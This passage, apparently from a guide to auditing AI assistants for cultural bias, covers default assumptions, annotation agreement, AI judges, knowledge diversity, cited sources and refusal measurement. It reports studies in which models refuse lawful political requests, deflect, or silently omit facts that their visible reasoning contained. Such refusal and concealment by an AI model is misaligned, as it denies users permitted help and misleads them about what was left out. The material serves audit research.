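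Like Arbabi and Kerschbaum, they converted the texts into numbers and measured distances in meaning, in this case between the averages for each group. A default counts as American if the metaphors with no country named are significantly closer to the American ones than to another country's. Six of 20 comparisons met this test, mostly on death and time. In two others the default was significantly closer to the other country, and the remaining 12 showed no significant difference. Four of the six have p-values below 0.001 and would survive a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. The lean towards the United States is therefore real for some subjects but far from general, at least in this one model.

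The distances are hard to interpret because they also depend on how stereotyped the other countries' metaphors are. In 17 of 20 attempts at an Indian metaphor for death, Gemini described a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky. Most of the Chinese metaphors were about a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Metaphors written without a specified country might be far from these images because the images are so specific, even if the metaphors aren't particularly American. An auditor could check by asking readers from several countries where they think each metaphor comes from.

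### Coding answers and measuring agreement

To find cultural assumptions in free text, annotators need a codebook, a list of codes with a rule for when each one applies. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote one to identify which country's laws seven models' answers assumed. They submitted 60 topics, such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese without naming a country. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of answers in English assumed American rules and 53.3% of answers in Chinese assumed Chinese rules.

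This table applies similar codes to the question "When does the school year start?"

| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One country | Applies one country's rules, whether or not it names the country | "Usually just after Labor Day" |
| Several countries | Names at least two countries and doesn't settle on one | "January in Kenya, September in England" |
| General | Fits no country in particular | "That depends on where you live" |
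| No answer | Refuses or goes off topic | "I can't help with that" |

Suppose two annotators, A and B, code 50 answers, and the auditor wants to know how well they agree on which answers assume one country.

| | B: one country | B: another code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one country | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| A: another code | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 answers, or 80%, but some of that agreement could be luck. A chose "one country" 52% of the time and B 48%, so by chance they would agree on 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.50, or half the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

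kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction matters most when one code is rare. If both annotators had chosen "one country" for only two answers and another code for 38, with the same ten disagreements, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would be 0.17. A low value often means that a rule is unclear, in which case the auditor can discuss the disagreements with the annotators, rewrite the rule and have them code a fresh sample.

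Annotators should work separately, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Some should come from the cultures concerned, since a Zambian reader may notice an outsider's tone that an American would miss. If Zambian annotators agree with each other but not with American ones, the auditor should report both sets of codes instead of averaging them.

People also miss cultural cues. Miao and colleagues asked annotators who had lived in the country concerned for at least five of the past 15 years to answer as the chatbot should. The annotators chose the right units for over 85% of users from that country, but for only a little over 75% of the American users mixed in with them. An auditor needs a human baseline like this before criticising a model for scoring less than 100%.

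### Language models as judges

Coding thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. Wang and Suresh coded all 2,520 of their answers by hand because a judge's own assumptions could reintroduce the bias they were studying. This risk is especially serious in a test of defaults, because a judge that treats American customs as normal might code "just after Labor Day" as general and miss the kind of answer the audit is meant to find.

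For *InsideOut*, two students coded 100 interviews, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.60. The researchers then compared seven candidate judges with the students using Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two coders. The results ranged from −0.16, which is worse than chance, to 0.53 for OpenAI's o4-mini, the judge they chose. Since that figure includes the students' agreement with each other, o4-mini's agreement with the students was probably closer to 0.5.

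The check covered only ten interviews per country, all by GPT-4o, which is too few to tell whether the judge makes more mistakes about some countries than others. If the judge wrongly detected an outsider in 5% of American interviews and 30% of Zambian ones, the measured gap would be 25 points even if every reporter had an insider's voice. The large gaps between the United States and Papua New Guinea are unlikely to come entirely from such errors, but smaller differences between countries could.

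The judge's instructions also affect its accuracy. Pawar and colleagues tested several versions of the instructions on 300 answers that people had labelled. The judge matched the human labels 79% of the time when told to use only the greeting, and 91% when told to use the first suggestion.

An auditor who uses a judge should have people code a sample from every country and publish the judge's error rate for each. A second judge from another developer can help find doubtful cases for people to review. But two judges can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement does not replace the human check.

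### Defaults that yield to context

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* gives this example of a default that changes with context. In its tests, adding even one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or city, greatly reduced the errors.

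Other defaults persist, as with the Northern Nigerian options in *DiSCo*. In intermediate cases, a model recognises the context but doesn't use it. After two cues, the models that Miao and colleagues tested could nearly always identify the user's country but often still gave the wrong units. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely solved this for the bigger models.

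Users can correct a default if the system drops it when they name a country. A teacher in Nairobi who reads that school starts in September can add "in Kenya" and ask again. But users have to notice the mistake first, and someone asking about unemployment insurance may not realise that the answer describes American rules. Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask for the user's location or state which country an answer covers. They warn against inferring location from language, since someone who writes in Chinese may live in Germany.

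In *Localized Cultural Knowledge*, naming a country also made stories more alike and more stereotyped. If a default persists, users can do little except choose another product, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

To tell the two kinds of default apart, an auditor can ask each question three times: with no cue, with an incidental cue such as a mention of Nakuru, a Kenyan city, and with the country named. If the share of answers that fit Kenya rises from 10% to 95% when the user names the country, naming it is enough to override the default. If the share reaches only 40%, most answers will still be wrong for Kenyan users who have said where they live.

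## Measuring whose knowledge the answers contain

An assistant that detects that its user is in Kenya still needs information about Kenya to answer well. The auditor can check whether its answers are less accurate about some places than others, whether they offer a narrow range of claims, and whose accounts those claims match. An assistant that gets every date of the Mau Mau uprising right but gives everyone the same twenty facts, all from British histories, would pass the accuracy check and fail the other two.

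### Accuracy by country and language

When a model gets a Nigerian fact wrong in Yorùbá, it may not know the fact, or it may have misunderstood the question. To separate these problems, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, used 100 questions about official statistics, such as the national fertility rate. They asked eight models each question about Nigeria, the UK and the US, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. These are the average percentages of correct answers in English and in Yorùbá, the language with the lowest scores:

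| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

Even in English, the models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language, which is true of the Nigerian questions. But switching to Yorùbá lowered scores on the American and British questions by 22 to 24 points, so language matters a great deal when a model has the relevant knowledge.

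The team also let the models answer in English while keeping the questions in the Nigerian languages. The scores barely changed, and Afolabi and colleagues infer that a model that fails in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact. But the model still had to understand a question in Yorùbá, so the result only rules out difficulty in writing the answer. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one survey report.

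The type of question can matter more than the country. In a second test, Claude Opus 5 answered English questions about all 54 African countries. It got 97.7% right on politics and 95.8% on culture, but only 26.0% on official statistics. An auditor would therefore judge the model accurate or inaccurate on Africa depending on whether they asked about capitals and landmarks or about child mortality. Statistics are difficult for models everywhere, so an auditor needs to ask the same kinds of questions about every country.

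In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) sorted questions by how their answers depend on place. They collected more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages from sources such as school exams and driving tests, and had GPT-5.5 translate them into English. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| What the question is about | Example | Original language | English translation |
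|---|---|---|---|
| Something that is the same everywhere | A law of physics | 77.2 | 75.2 |
| A rule that differs between countries | The voting age | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| A widely documented fact about a place | A major historical event | 83.8 | 81.7 |
| A fact recorded mainly in local sources | A traditional instrument | 69.3 | 60.8 |

In the original languages, the models scored 14.5 points lower on local facts than on widely documented ones. The sorting may have exaggerated this gap, because GPT-5.5 labeled which facts English sources document poorly and may have included facts just because it couldn't recall them. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

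The 23 models as a group did no better than guessing in either language on 13.6% of the questions in the last two categories. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these questions. A single score for all countries can hide such gaps. On *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, models did worst on Africa and Asia, but this hardly affected their overall scores because 78% of the items were about North America.

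It is less clear whether auditors should expect better answers in the local language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that models answered questions about a country best in Western languages, even when the country's own language was not Western. The four models in the table did better in the original languages, particularly on local facts. Some of that difference may come from translation errors, which Romanou and colleagues did not fully check. But 18 of the 20 open-weight models they tested did better in English on facts about particular places. An auditor should therefore ask questions in both English and the local language.

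Models built for a region do not always answer questions about it more accurately than general-purpose models. On *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of knowledge about India, the general-purpose Gemma 4 scored higher than Sarvam, an Indian model of similar size, in all ten languages.

A low score can also reflect caution. In *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026), models had to say whether an expression belonged to a particular country's Spanish. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 86% of the time when it answered yes, but it recognised only 1.5% of the genuine expressions. Its zero scores for 15 countries reflect how rarely it answered yes more than a lack of knowledge about each country's Spanish.

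### Counting the different claims

A model can be accurate and still tell everyone the same few things. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study they revised in 2026, developed a way to measure epistemic diversity, which they define as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of answers. It has five steps:

1. Ask about one topic in many ways. The team took 200 templates at random from a collection of realistic requests, such as "write me an essay about" a topic, after removing fiction and other unsuitable tasks. Every model received all 200 for every topic.
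2. Split the answers into single claims. Llama 3.1 70B read each answer three sentences at a time and listed the separate statements about the topic.
3. Group claims that mean the same. A smaller model checks whether each of two claims follows from the other (mutual entailment). "Nairobi is Kenya's capital" and "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi" belong together. "Nairobi, Kenya's capital, began as a railway depot" implies the first claim, but the first does not imply it, so it counts as a different claim.
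4. Calculate the diversity of the groups.
5. Reduce the samples to the same level of completeness before comparing models.

The program compares each claim with only the six most similar earlier ones, because checking every pair would take too long. Similarity alone would not be enough to group claims, because contradictory claims can be worded almost identically. On the team's measure, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a similarity of 0.94 out of 1.

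The fourth step uses Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use to count species:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. Suppose a model makes four different claims about a topic, one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each. The sum is

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94,

and exp(0.94) is about 2.6. The model is as diverse as one that makes 2.6 claims equally often. If it made all four equally often, the result would be 4. Simply counting the groups would give 4 in both cases.

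The fifth step is necessary because a sample that captures nearly everything a narrow model has to say may miss much of what a more varied model would say. The team estimates how complete a sample is, or its coverage, from the number of rare claims in it:

coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)].

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups with only one claim, and f₂ is the number with two. With 100 claims, 10 groups of one and 5 groups of two,

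coverage = 1 − 0.10 × 990 / (990 + 10) ≈ 0.90.

A coverage of 0.90 means there is about a 10% chance that the next claim would be one the model hasn't made yet. If a second model's sample had a coverage of 0.98, the auditor would remove claims from it at random until its coverage also fell to 0.90 before comparing the two diversity scores.

### Results for 27 models

Wright and colleagues applied this to 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. They used 155 topics, of which 30 were general and the rest were people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered both from memory and with extracts from web pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This produced 1.7 million answers and 70 million claims. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on up to 40 Google results per topic.

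Newer models were generally more diverse, except in the Qwen family. Of the models, GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o. The web pages scored 3,110. Adding web extracts raised the models' average from about 940 to about 1,600. Large models scored lower than small ones. Wright and colleagues think this may be because large models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

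Errors may also explain the effect of size. The method doesn't check whether claims are true, so an invented battle counts as much toward diversity as a real one, and small models tend to make more mistakes. Pressing a model for variety can also produce errors. When Kirsten and colleagues repeatedly asked for people in a given profession who had not already come up, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid. An auditor should check a sample of the rare claims before praising a model for its diversity.

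The grouping of claims is also imperfect. Two people's ratings of how well the claims in a group belonged together had a correlation of only 0.44. A third person settled the disagreements, and the researchers then used a language model to check a larger sample. The model classified about 14% of the ungrouped claims it was shown as belonging in the group beside them. Such errors make every score too high. They would matter less for comparing models if they affected all models equally, but they might raise scores more for models that vary their wording more.

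The web baseline comes from a single day's search, on 1 January 2026, with Google set to the United States. It probably understates the web's diversity, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples. However, 40 pages usually have many authors, and few people read them all. The study shows that the web as a whole offers more varied claims than one model does, but not that someone who reads a single page learns more than someone who reads a single answer.

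The American search settings matter more for comparisons between countries. Web extracts increased diversity most for general topics and those about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The increase was larger for countries with more diverse search results (correlation 0.73). Searching from Ethiopia might produce more varied pages about Ethiopian topics. Searches for the Kenyan audit should therefore run from Kenya, in both Swahili and English.

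### Knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson uses the term "knowledge collapse" for the possibility that people will increasingly get their knowledge through AI systems that present only a narrow part of it. Knowledge outside that part would then become harder to find, even if nobody deletes it. This could happen even as models improve and their scores rise, if people use models in place of a more varied source. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of web extracts could disappear if AI-written text comes to dominate the web.

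Diversity scores based on 200 different requests are also a poor measure of what one person sees. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish between the answers a model gives by default and those it can give under persistent questioning. In ten answers to the same request for a well-known member of a profession, models named only 1.9 to 4 different valid people on average. They named many more when the user asked for alternatives or for several people at once. For some models and tasks, the default answers covered only a hundredth of what persistent questioning could produce. An auditor can report the diversity of both kinds of answers.

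### English and local accounts

For eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language to find out whose accounts the claims matched. They used only answers that the models gave from memory, discarded claims that appeared in neither version, and measured the diversity of the rest. For five countries, the models reproduced a significantly wider range of claims from English Wikipedia than from the local-language version. The range from the local-language version was not significantly wider for any country.

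The choice of topics may have contributed to this result, because the researchers only used topics with a reasonably good English article, and a longer article offers more claims to match. The prompts were also in English, so the results describe what an English-speaking user gets. The models might follow local accounts more closely when prompted in the local language. An auditor could test for both effects by repeating the requests in that language and choosing topics with articles of similar length in both languages.

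Wikipedia is a convenient but rough proxy for local knowledge. Each edition serves a language rather than a country, so people in Spain help write Spanish Wikipedia's articles about Argentina. Editors may also rely on foreign sources or translate the English article. In Kenya, much local scholarship is in English, so comparing English with Swahili Wikipedia would wrongly count Kenyan historians' work in English as foreign knowledge. The reading lists from Kenyan universities and the schoolbooks proposed earlier would be better references.

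English sources alone are too limited. Researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of 913 non-English questions in *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions from local sources in several languages.

### Checking which sources an assistant cites

When an assistant searches the web, the auditor can look at its sources directly. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) collected 1,901 news events from nine countries and turned each into a question. They sent the questions to three search engines and four language models with web search, in English and the local language, and set the user's location to either the United States or the country concerned.

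They measured how varied the news sources were by calculating the chance that two outlets, one picked at random from each of two answers, are the same. Dividing 1 by that chance gives the effective number of outlets. A 1% chance means the system's sources overlap as much as if it drew evenly on 100 outlets. This measure gives more weight to common items than Hill–Shannon diversity does. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1 / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 1.9, compared with 2.6 above, so auditors can't compare effective numbers from the two formulas.

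For English questions about events in one country, every language model drew on fewer outlets than the search engines did. Results in the local languages were mixed, with Grok drawing on more outlets than the search engines. But when people asked about their own country in its own language, the share of domestic news was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower in all four models than the search engines' average of 41.3%.

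Kerche and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025 through developer interfaces. Pu and colleagues found that the pages cited there differ from those cited in the consumer product. Kerche and colleagues could count only the sources GPT-4o mini cited, but they counted every page the other models retrieved. The study is therefore a better guide to method than to what a user in Bogotá sees today.

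*Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (Zha and Chang, 2026) studied the AI summaries above Google's search results in May 2026. For health questions in English, 48.2% of the cited sources were local in Australia and 41.3% in the UK, but only 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. Asking in the local language instead of English raised the local share from 2.7% to 36.4% in South Korea and from 16.6% to 57.5% in Japan.

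The Nigerian figure is probably too low. Zha and Chang identified local sources by the country code in their web addresses, so a Nigerian hospital whose address ends in ".com" or ".org" would not count. Kerche and colleagues also used registration records and visitor traffic, and classified the 500 most common news sites by hand. Whichever method auditors choose, they should also ask whether a local source would answer the question better. A foreign hospital's website can explain how malaria spreads, but it may not cover which treatments Nigerian clinics offer.

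Foreign sources can also change the answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. For the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but the chatbots found English sources that gave it as 10–12%.

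Suzgun and colleagues count such an answer as an error because it differs from the BBC article, although the English figure may be right for another year or definition. Some of the gap between languages may therefore arise because sources disagree. The BBC also restricts AI companies' access to its site, and several of the chatbots almost never cited it. But those restrictions don't explain why Hindi did worse than the other five languages.

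A citation does not prove that the answer came from the cited page. The chatbots that cited sources more often were not significantly more accurate. An auditor should open a sample of the links and check whether each page contains the claim next to it. It also helps to choose questions that people in the region ask, because the query collections used in such audits can over-represent users in the Global North (*Synthetic Sources?*, 2026).

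### Theories that the answers leave out

A model could make a thousand different claims about African economies that all come from the World Bank's way of thinking. Their Hill–Shannon diversity would be high because the measure treats every claim as separate and does not account for the theory behind it. A close reading can reveal what the answers leave out.

McKenna and Tshuma did this with 16 answers about development, four each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. When asked how the "developed world" differs from the "underdeveloped world", none of the assistants mentioned the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's 1972 argument that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. Their answers to that question also didn't mention the economist Samir Amin or the philosophers Frantz Fanon and Achille Mbembe. On how aid organisations should work in Africa, all four recommended local ownership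 and capacity building, and none asked whether aid can produce development at all. One answer from Claude cited *Dead Aid*, by the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, but only to show that a debate exists.

These omissions are easy to verify but harder to interpret without a comparison. A short answer to "What do developing countries need?" might name no theorists at all. McKenna and Tshuma don't report how often the answers named Western economists, or what an African textbook would say in the same space. Both authors are critical of the technology and say that their own position shapes their reading.

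An auditor could measure whose explanations of poverty the models give by asking economists from several African universities to list the main ones they teach. Readers who don't know which model wrote an answer could record which of these explanations it uses. Introductory textbooks would provide a baseline. As in the test for hermeneutical injustice, the auditor could then ask each model directly about the explanations it left out.

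The same method would suit historical interpretation, where evidence is still limited. In *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*, Celli and Samal found that Chinese models tended to attribute the power of past elites to force, while American models tended to attribute it to wealth. However, they used only one response from each of six models.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

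All these comparisons depend on text. Even the local facts that Romanou and colleagues tested come mostly from written exams, and Wright and colleagues excluded obscure topics. Yet *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (2025) notes that oral accounts hold cultural knowledge that rarely appears in official records. The problem affects even large communities. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but, according to Khanna and Li, very little presence on the platforms that supply most training text.

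One way to fill gaps in the written record is to transcribe oral knowledge. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) describes a system that uses speech recognition to turn recordings of such knowledge into a searchable collection. An auditor could use a collection like this as a reference once speakers of the language had corrected the transcripts. But a transcript leaves out much of a performance and records only one version of a story that may vary between tellers.

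Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, compared models' output with texts from three Indian traditions, including the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced versions further from these texts than English prompts did, by up to 27 percentage points. The models may have learned the traditions mainly through English, or the software that scores similarity may work less well in the other languages. Listeners who know the epic could tell which explanation is right.

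Even when no written source records a community's knowledge, the auditor can still test whether a model admits what it doesn't know. Suppose Kikuyu elders know the details of a local ceremony, and nobody has published them. The auditor asks the assistant about that ceremony by name, and also about one the elders have made up. The assistant should say it has no reliable information about either. If it confidently describes both, the elders can identify the false details and judge whether they resemble stereotypes of African ritual.

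The elders should decide what the auditor may record or publish. Prompts should contain only the name, because a provider may keep what people type and use it for training. This test can detect invented answers, but it can't measure how much a model leaves out. Unless the auditor finds another way to estimate that, the report should list oral knowledge as untested.

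## Estimating refusals without the refusal logs

An assistant may know about the detention camps of the Mau Mau uprising and still decline to discuss them. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can find and count posts that a social network deletes, whereas only the user who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. Without the provider's refusal log, an auditor has to send test prompts and count the refusals.

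### Forms of non-answer

In many replies, an assistant withholds an answer without saying so. The table shows five ways it could fail to answer the question "What happened in the detention camps during the Mau Mau uprising?"

| Form | Invented example | How to code it |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | "Blocked for safety reasons", or an empty reply | There is no answer text. Save the error code and try again later, in case of a technical fault |
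| Refusal | "I can't discuss this topic" | The reply openly declines. Note whether the same wording follows other questions |
| Deflection | "Kenya's museums are a good place to learn about this period" | The reply neither declines nor attempts an answer |
| Partial answer | Describes the camps but says it can't go into the use of torture | The reply answers part of the question and openly declines the rest |
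| Silent omission | Describes the camps and never mentions torture | The reply looks complete but lacks a fact in the auditor's reference account |

The form of a non-answer can hint at whether a filter or the model's training produced it. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) assume that an error, or a stock sentence repeated across many different questions, comes from a separate filter. They attribute refusals in fresh wording to the model's training. Some of these turned out to be statements that the model didn't know the person it was asked about, so "I don't know" answers need to be coded separately from refusals.

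Studies differ on whether to count false answers as possible censorship. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a Chinese model that called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu treat completely inaccurate answers as a possible sign of censorship because such answers withhold the correct information. Noels and colleagues exclude them because a provider is unlikely to make its model invent things on purpose. Models from outside China also got 6% to 10% of Pan and Xu's questions completely wrong, so a false answer alone is weak evidence of suppression.

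The coding rules can greatly change the result. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote yes or no in 48 Swiss referendums and coded ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refusals, so a model that set out both sides at length would count as refusing. Graders can also miss refusals. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes gave good marks to replies that sounded helpful but didn't engage with the request.

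The choice of judge may matter less when the categories are clear. SpeechMap, a project that tests how readily models help with controversial speech, sorts replies into complete, evasive and denied. When it switched to a cheaper AI judge, the share of denials stayed at 28.3%. The overall share can stay the same even if the judge makes errors in one language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found unusually few refusals by one model in German, and its researchers read the replies to check that they were real answers.

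### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

Silent omission is the hardest form of refusal to measure, because the auditor has to know what the answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues used other models as the reference. They had 14 models describe political figures, and recorded an omission when a model left out a crime or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Most of the models were Western, which may exaggerate omissions by the non-Western ones, and the method can't detect anything that most models leave out.

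DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can read both. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared the two in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. In February and March 2025, they asked the model in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material that the Chinese authorities have censored. They also asked it to comment on 20 baseline topics with no connection to China, such as the death of Elizabeth II.

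Only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%) produced an outright refusal, of which four were error messages and eight were empty replies. For the rest, the researchers calculated a relevance score:

relevance = (topic keywords in the answer / topic keywords in the reasoning) × 100.

The score was zero for 72 of the 646 topics (11.1%), meaning that the reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but the answer contained none. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed six-sevenths of the suppression that Qiu and colleagues recorded. Most of the 72 answers concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Topics about the legal system, politics and history had the highest rates of zero scores, while those about technology and the environment had none.

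Keywords are a crude measure because an answer can discuss a subject in other words, or repeat the keyword without discussing the subject. The training that shaped the answer may also have shaped the reasoning, so the reasoning isn't a neutral reference. Qiu and colleagues suspect that on some historical topics the model avoided the question in both its reasoning and its answer.

They also had another DeepSeek model, V3, write an answer from R1's reasoning, and listed the words that appeared only in V3's version. These included "government" and "transparency", which is consistent with suppression. But the most common of these words included "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which might only mean that V3 was reviewing the reasoning as a piece of text.

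None of the 20 baseline topics produced a refusal or a score of zero, but this could be chance. Even if 11.1% of baseline answers also scored zero in the long run, a sample of 20 would contain none about one time in ten. Baseline answers kept significantly more of the keywords overall, so the difference is probably real. Its cause is unclear because the baseline topics were about entirely different subjects. DeepSeek might have reacted to the mention of China, to criticism of a government, or to the kind of event.

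### Changing only the country

A model can refuse a political request for ordinary safety reasons. If it won't help to organise a protest in Shanghai, it may also refuse to help with one in Chicago. Matched prompts that differ only in the country can separate general caution from bias about a particular country, because general caution should affect both versions equally.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried another way to separate censorship from safety refusals. They took the subjects of politically sensitive requests and asked the model whether it could answer questions about them. They counted a refusal of this milder question as censorship, since it asks for nothing harmful. However, a cautious model might avoid a subject whichever country it concerns, and only asking the same question about other countries would reveal this.

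Liu and colleagues used matched prompts in a study of ten models from September 2026. They wrote 216 requests from an ordinary citizen, all for lawful and peaceful activities, on 18 policy topics such as pensions and election procedures. The requests varied in three ways:

- The setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed.
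- The user wanted either to organise other people, for example in a petition or a strike, or to research and write something alone.
- The user either supported or opposed the government's policy.

Another 12 requests, for events such as a charity book drive, had no political content. The table shows the percentage of political requests in English that the models openly refused.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place | Organising others | Working alone |
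|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four US-developed | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

The Chinese-developed models were about 62 percentage points more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign democracy. The results for invented places show that this wasn't a reaction to place names in general. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave a practical plan for a petition in Canada, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

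The user's goal affected refusals more than the user's political side. Among the Chinese-developed models, wanting to organise others raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, while opposing the government raised it by 15. For users who supported the government, the rate rose from 23.6% to 53.7% when they wanted to organise others. Organising a non-political event raised it by only 8 points, so a general tendency to refuse help with organising explains only part of the effect.

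Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found a similar pattern on Chinese social media in 2013, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective and refused 42% of requests to criticise the government that involved no organising. Three of the four models could reliably tell these requests from ones that did involve organising when Liu and colleagues asked them to, so confusion doesn't explain the extra refusals.

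Matched prompts show that the country affects refusals, but not why. The US-developed models also refused more requests about China, and refused none about foreign democracies or American cities. These refusals may have been meant to protect users, since organising a strike is riskier in China than in Canada. User protection could also explain part of the Chinese models' gap, though that gap was nearly three times as large.

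#### Comparing groups of developers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese-developed models refuse more political requests as a group. Because some models may be more cautious overall, they compared harmful political requests with equally severe non-political ones, such as those about hacking. The difference between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the figure fell to −0.9.

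Pan and Xu also found wide variation among models from the same country. On their 145 questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan. All five models from outside China were below 3%. This divide between Chinese and other models is much clearer than the one Liu and colleagues found, but Pan and Xu tested different models, mostly from 2023, and only on China. The differences were smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just more cautious or less capable. An auditor can more easily defend a claim about how a named model treats two versions of a request than one about "Chinese models" or "American models".

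### Calculating the difference

Suppose an auditor sends an assistant 200 matched pairs of requests. One version of each is about the developer's home country and the other about a foreign one. These are the invented results:

| | Foreign version refused | Foreign version answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home version refused | 25 | 95 | 120 |
| Home version answered | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

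The assistant refused 120 of the 200 home-country requests (60%) and 30 of the 200 foreign ones (15%), a difference of 45 percentage points. The difference comes entirely from the 100 pairs in which it refused only one version. It refused only the home-country version in 95 of these pairs and only the foreign version in 5, and (95 − 5) / 200 = 0.45. The 25 pairs in which it refused both versions, which may reflect ordinary safety rules, and the 75 in which it answered both don't affect the difference.

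The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(95 + 5 − (95 − 5)² / 200) / 200 = 1.96 × √59.5 / 200 ≈ 0.076,

or about 7.6 points. The true difference for requests of this kind therefore probably lies between 37 and 53 points. If the auditor ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples, the margin would be 8.4 points.

If the country made no difference, a split of 95 to 5 would be almost impossible by McNemar's test, which Karim and colleagues' maths problems illustrated earlier. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* applied this test to prompts with and without an opening that mentioned a supreme court. In French, that opening raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of prompts about sexual content from 9% to 56%. Because context that seems harmless can have such a large effect, both prompts in a pair need exactly the same surrounding text.

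The margin assumes that the pairs are independent, so it would be too narrow if the auditor wrote ten pairs on each of 20 topics, for the reasons given in the section on planning the queries. The calculation is also worth doing twice, once with open refusals only and once with deflections and partial answers included. If the results differ, the auditor should report both.

### Other developers and other languages

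For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, asked models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising political leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five permissive countries, according to the board's *An Export We Don’t Want*. Some replies said that criticising the authorities might be illegal, and others cited safety. If a model applies a country's speech laws to users everywhere, someone in London could be unable to get a poem mocking that country's ruler.

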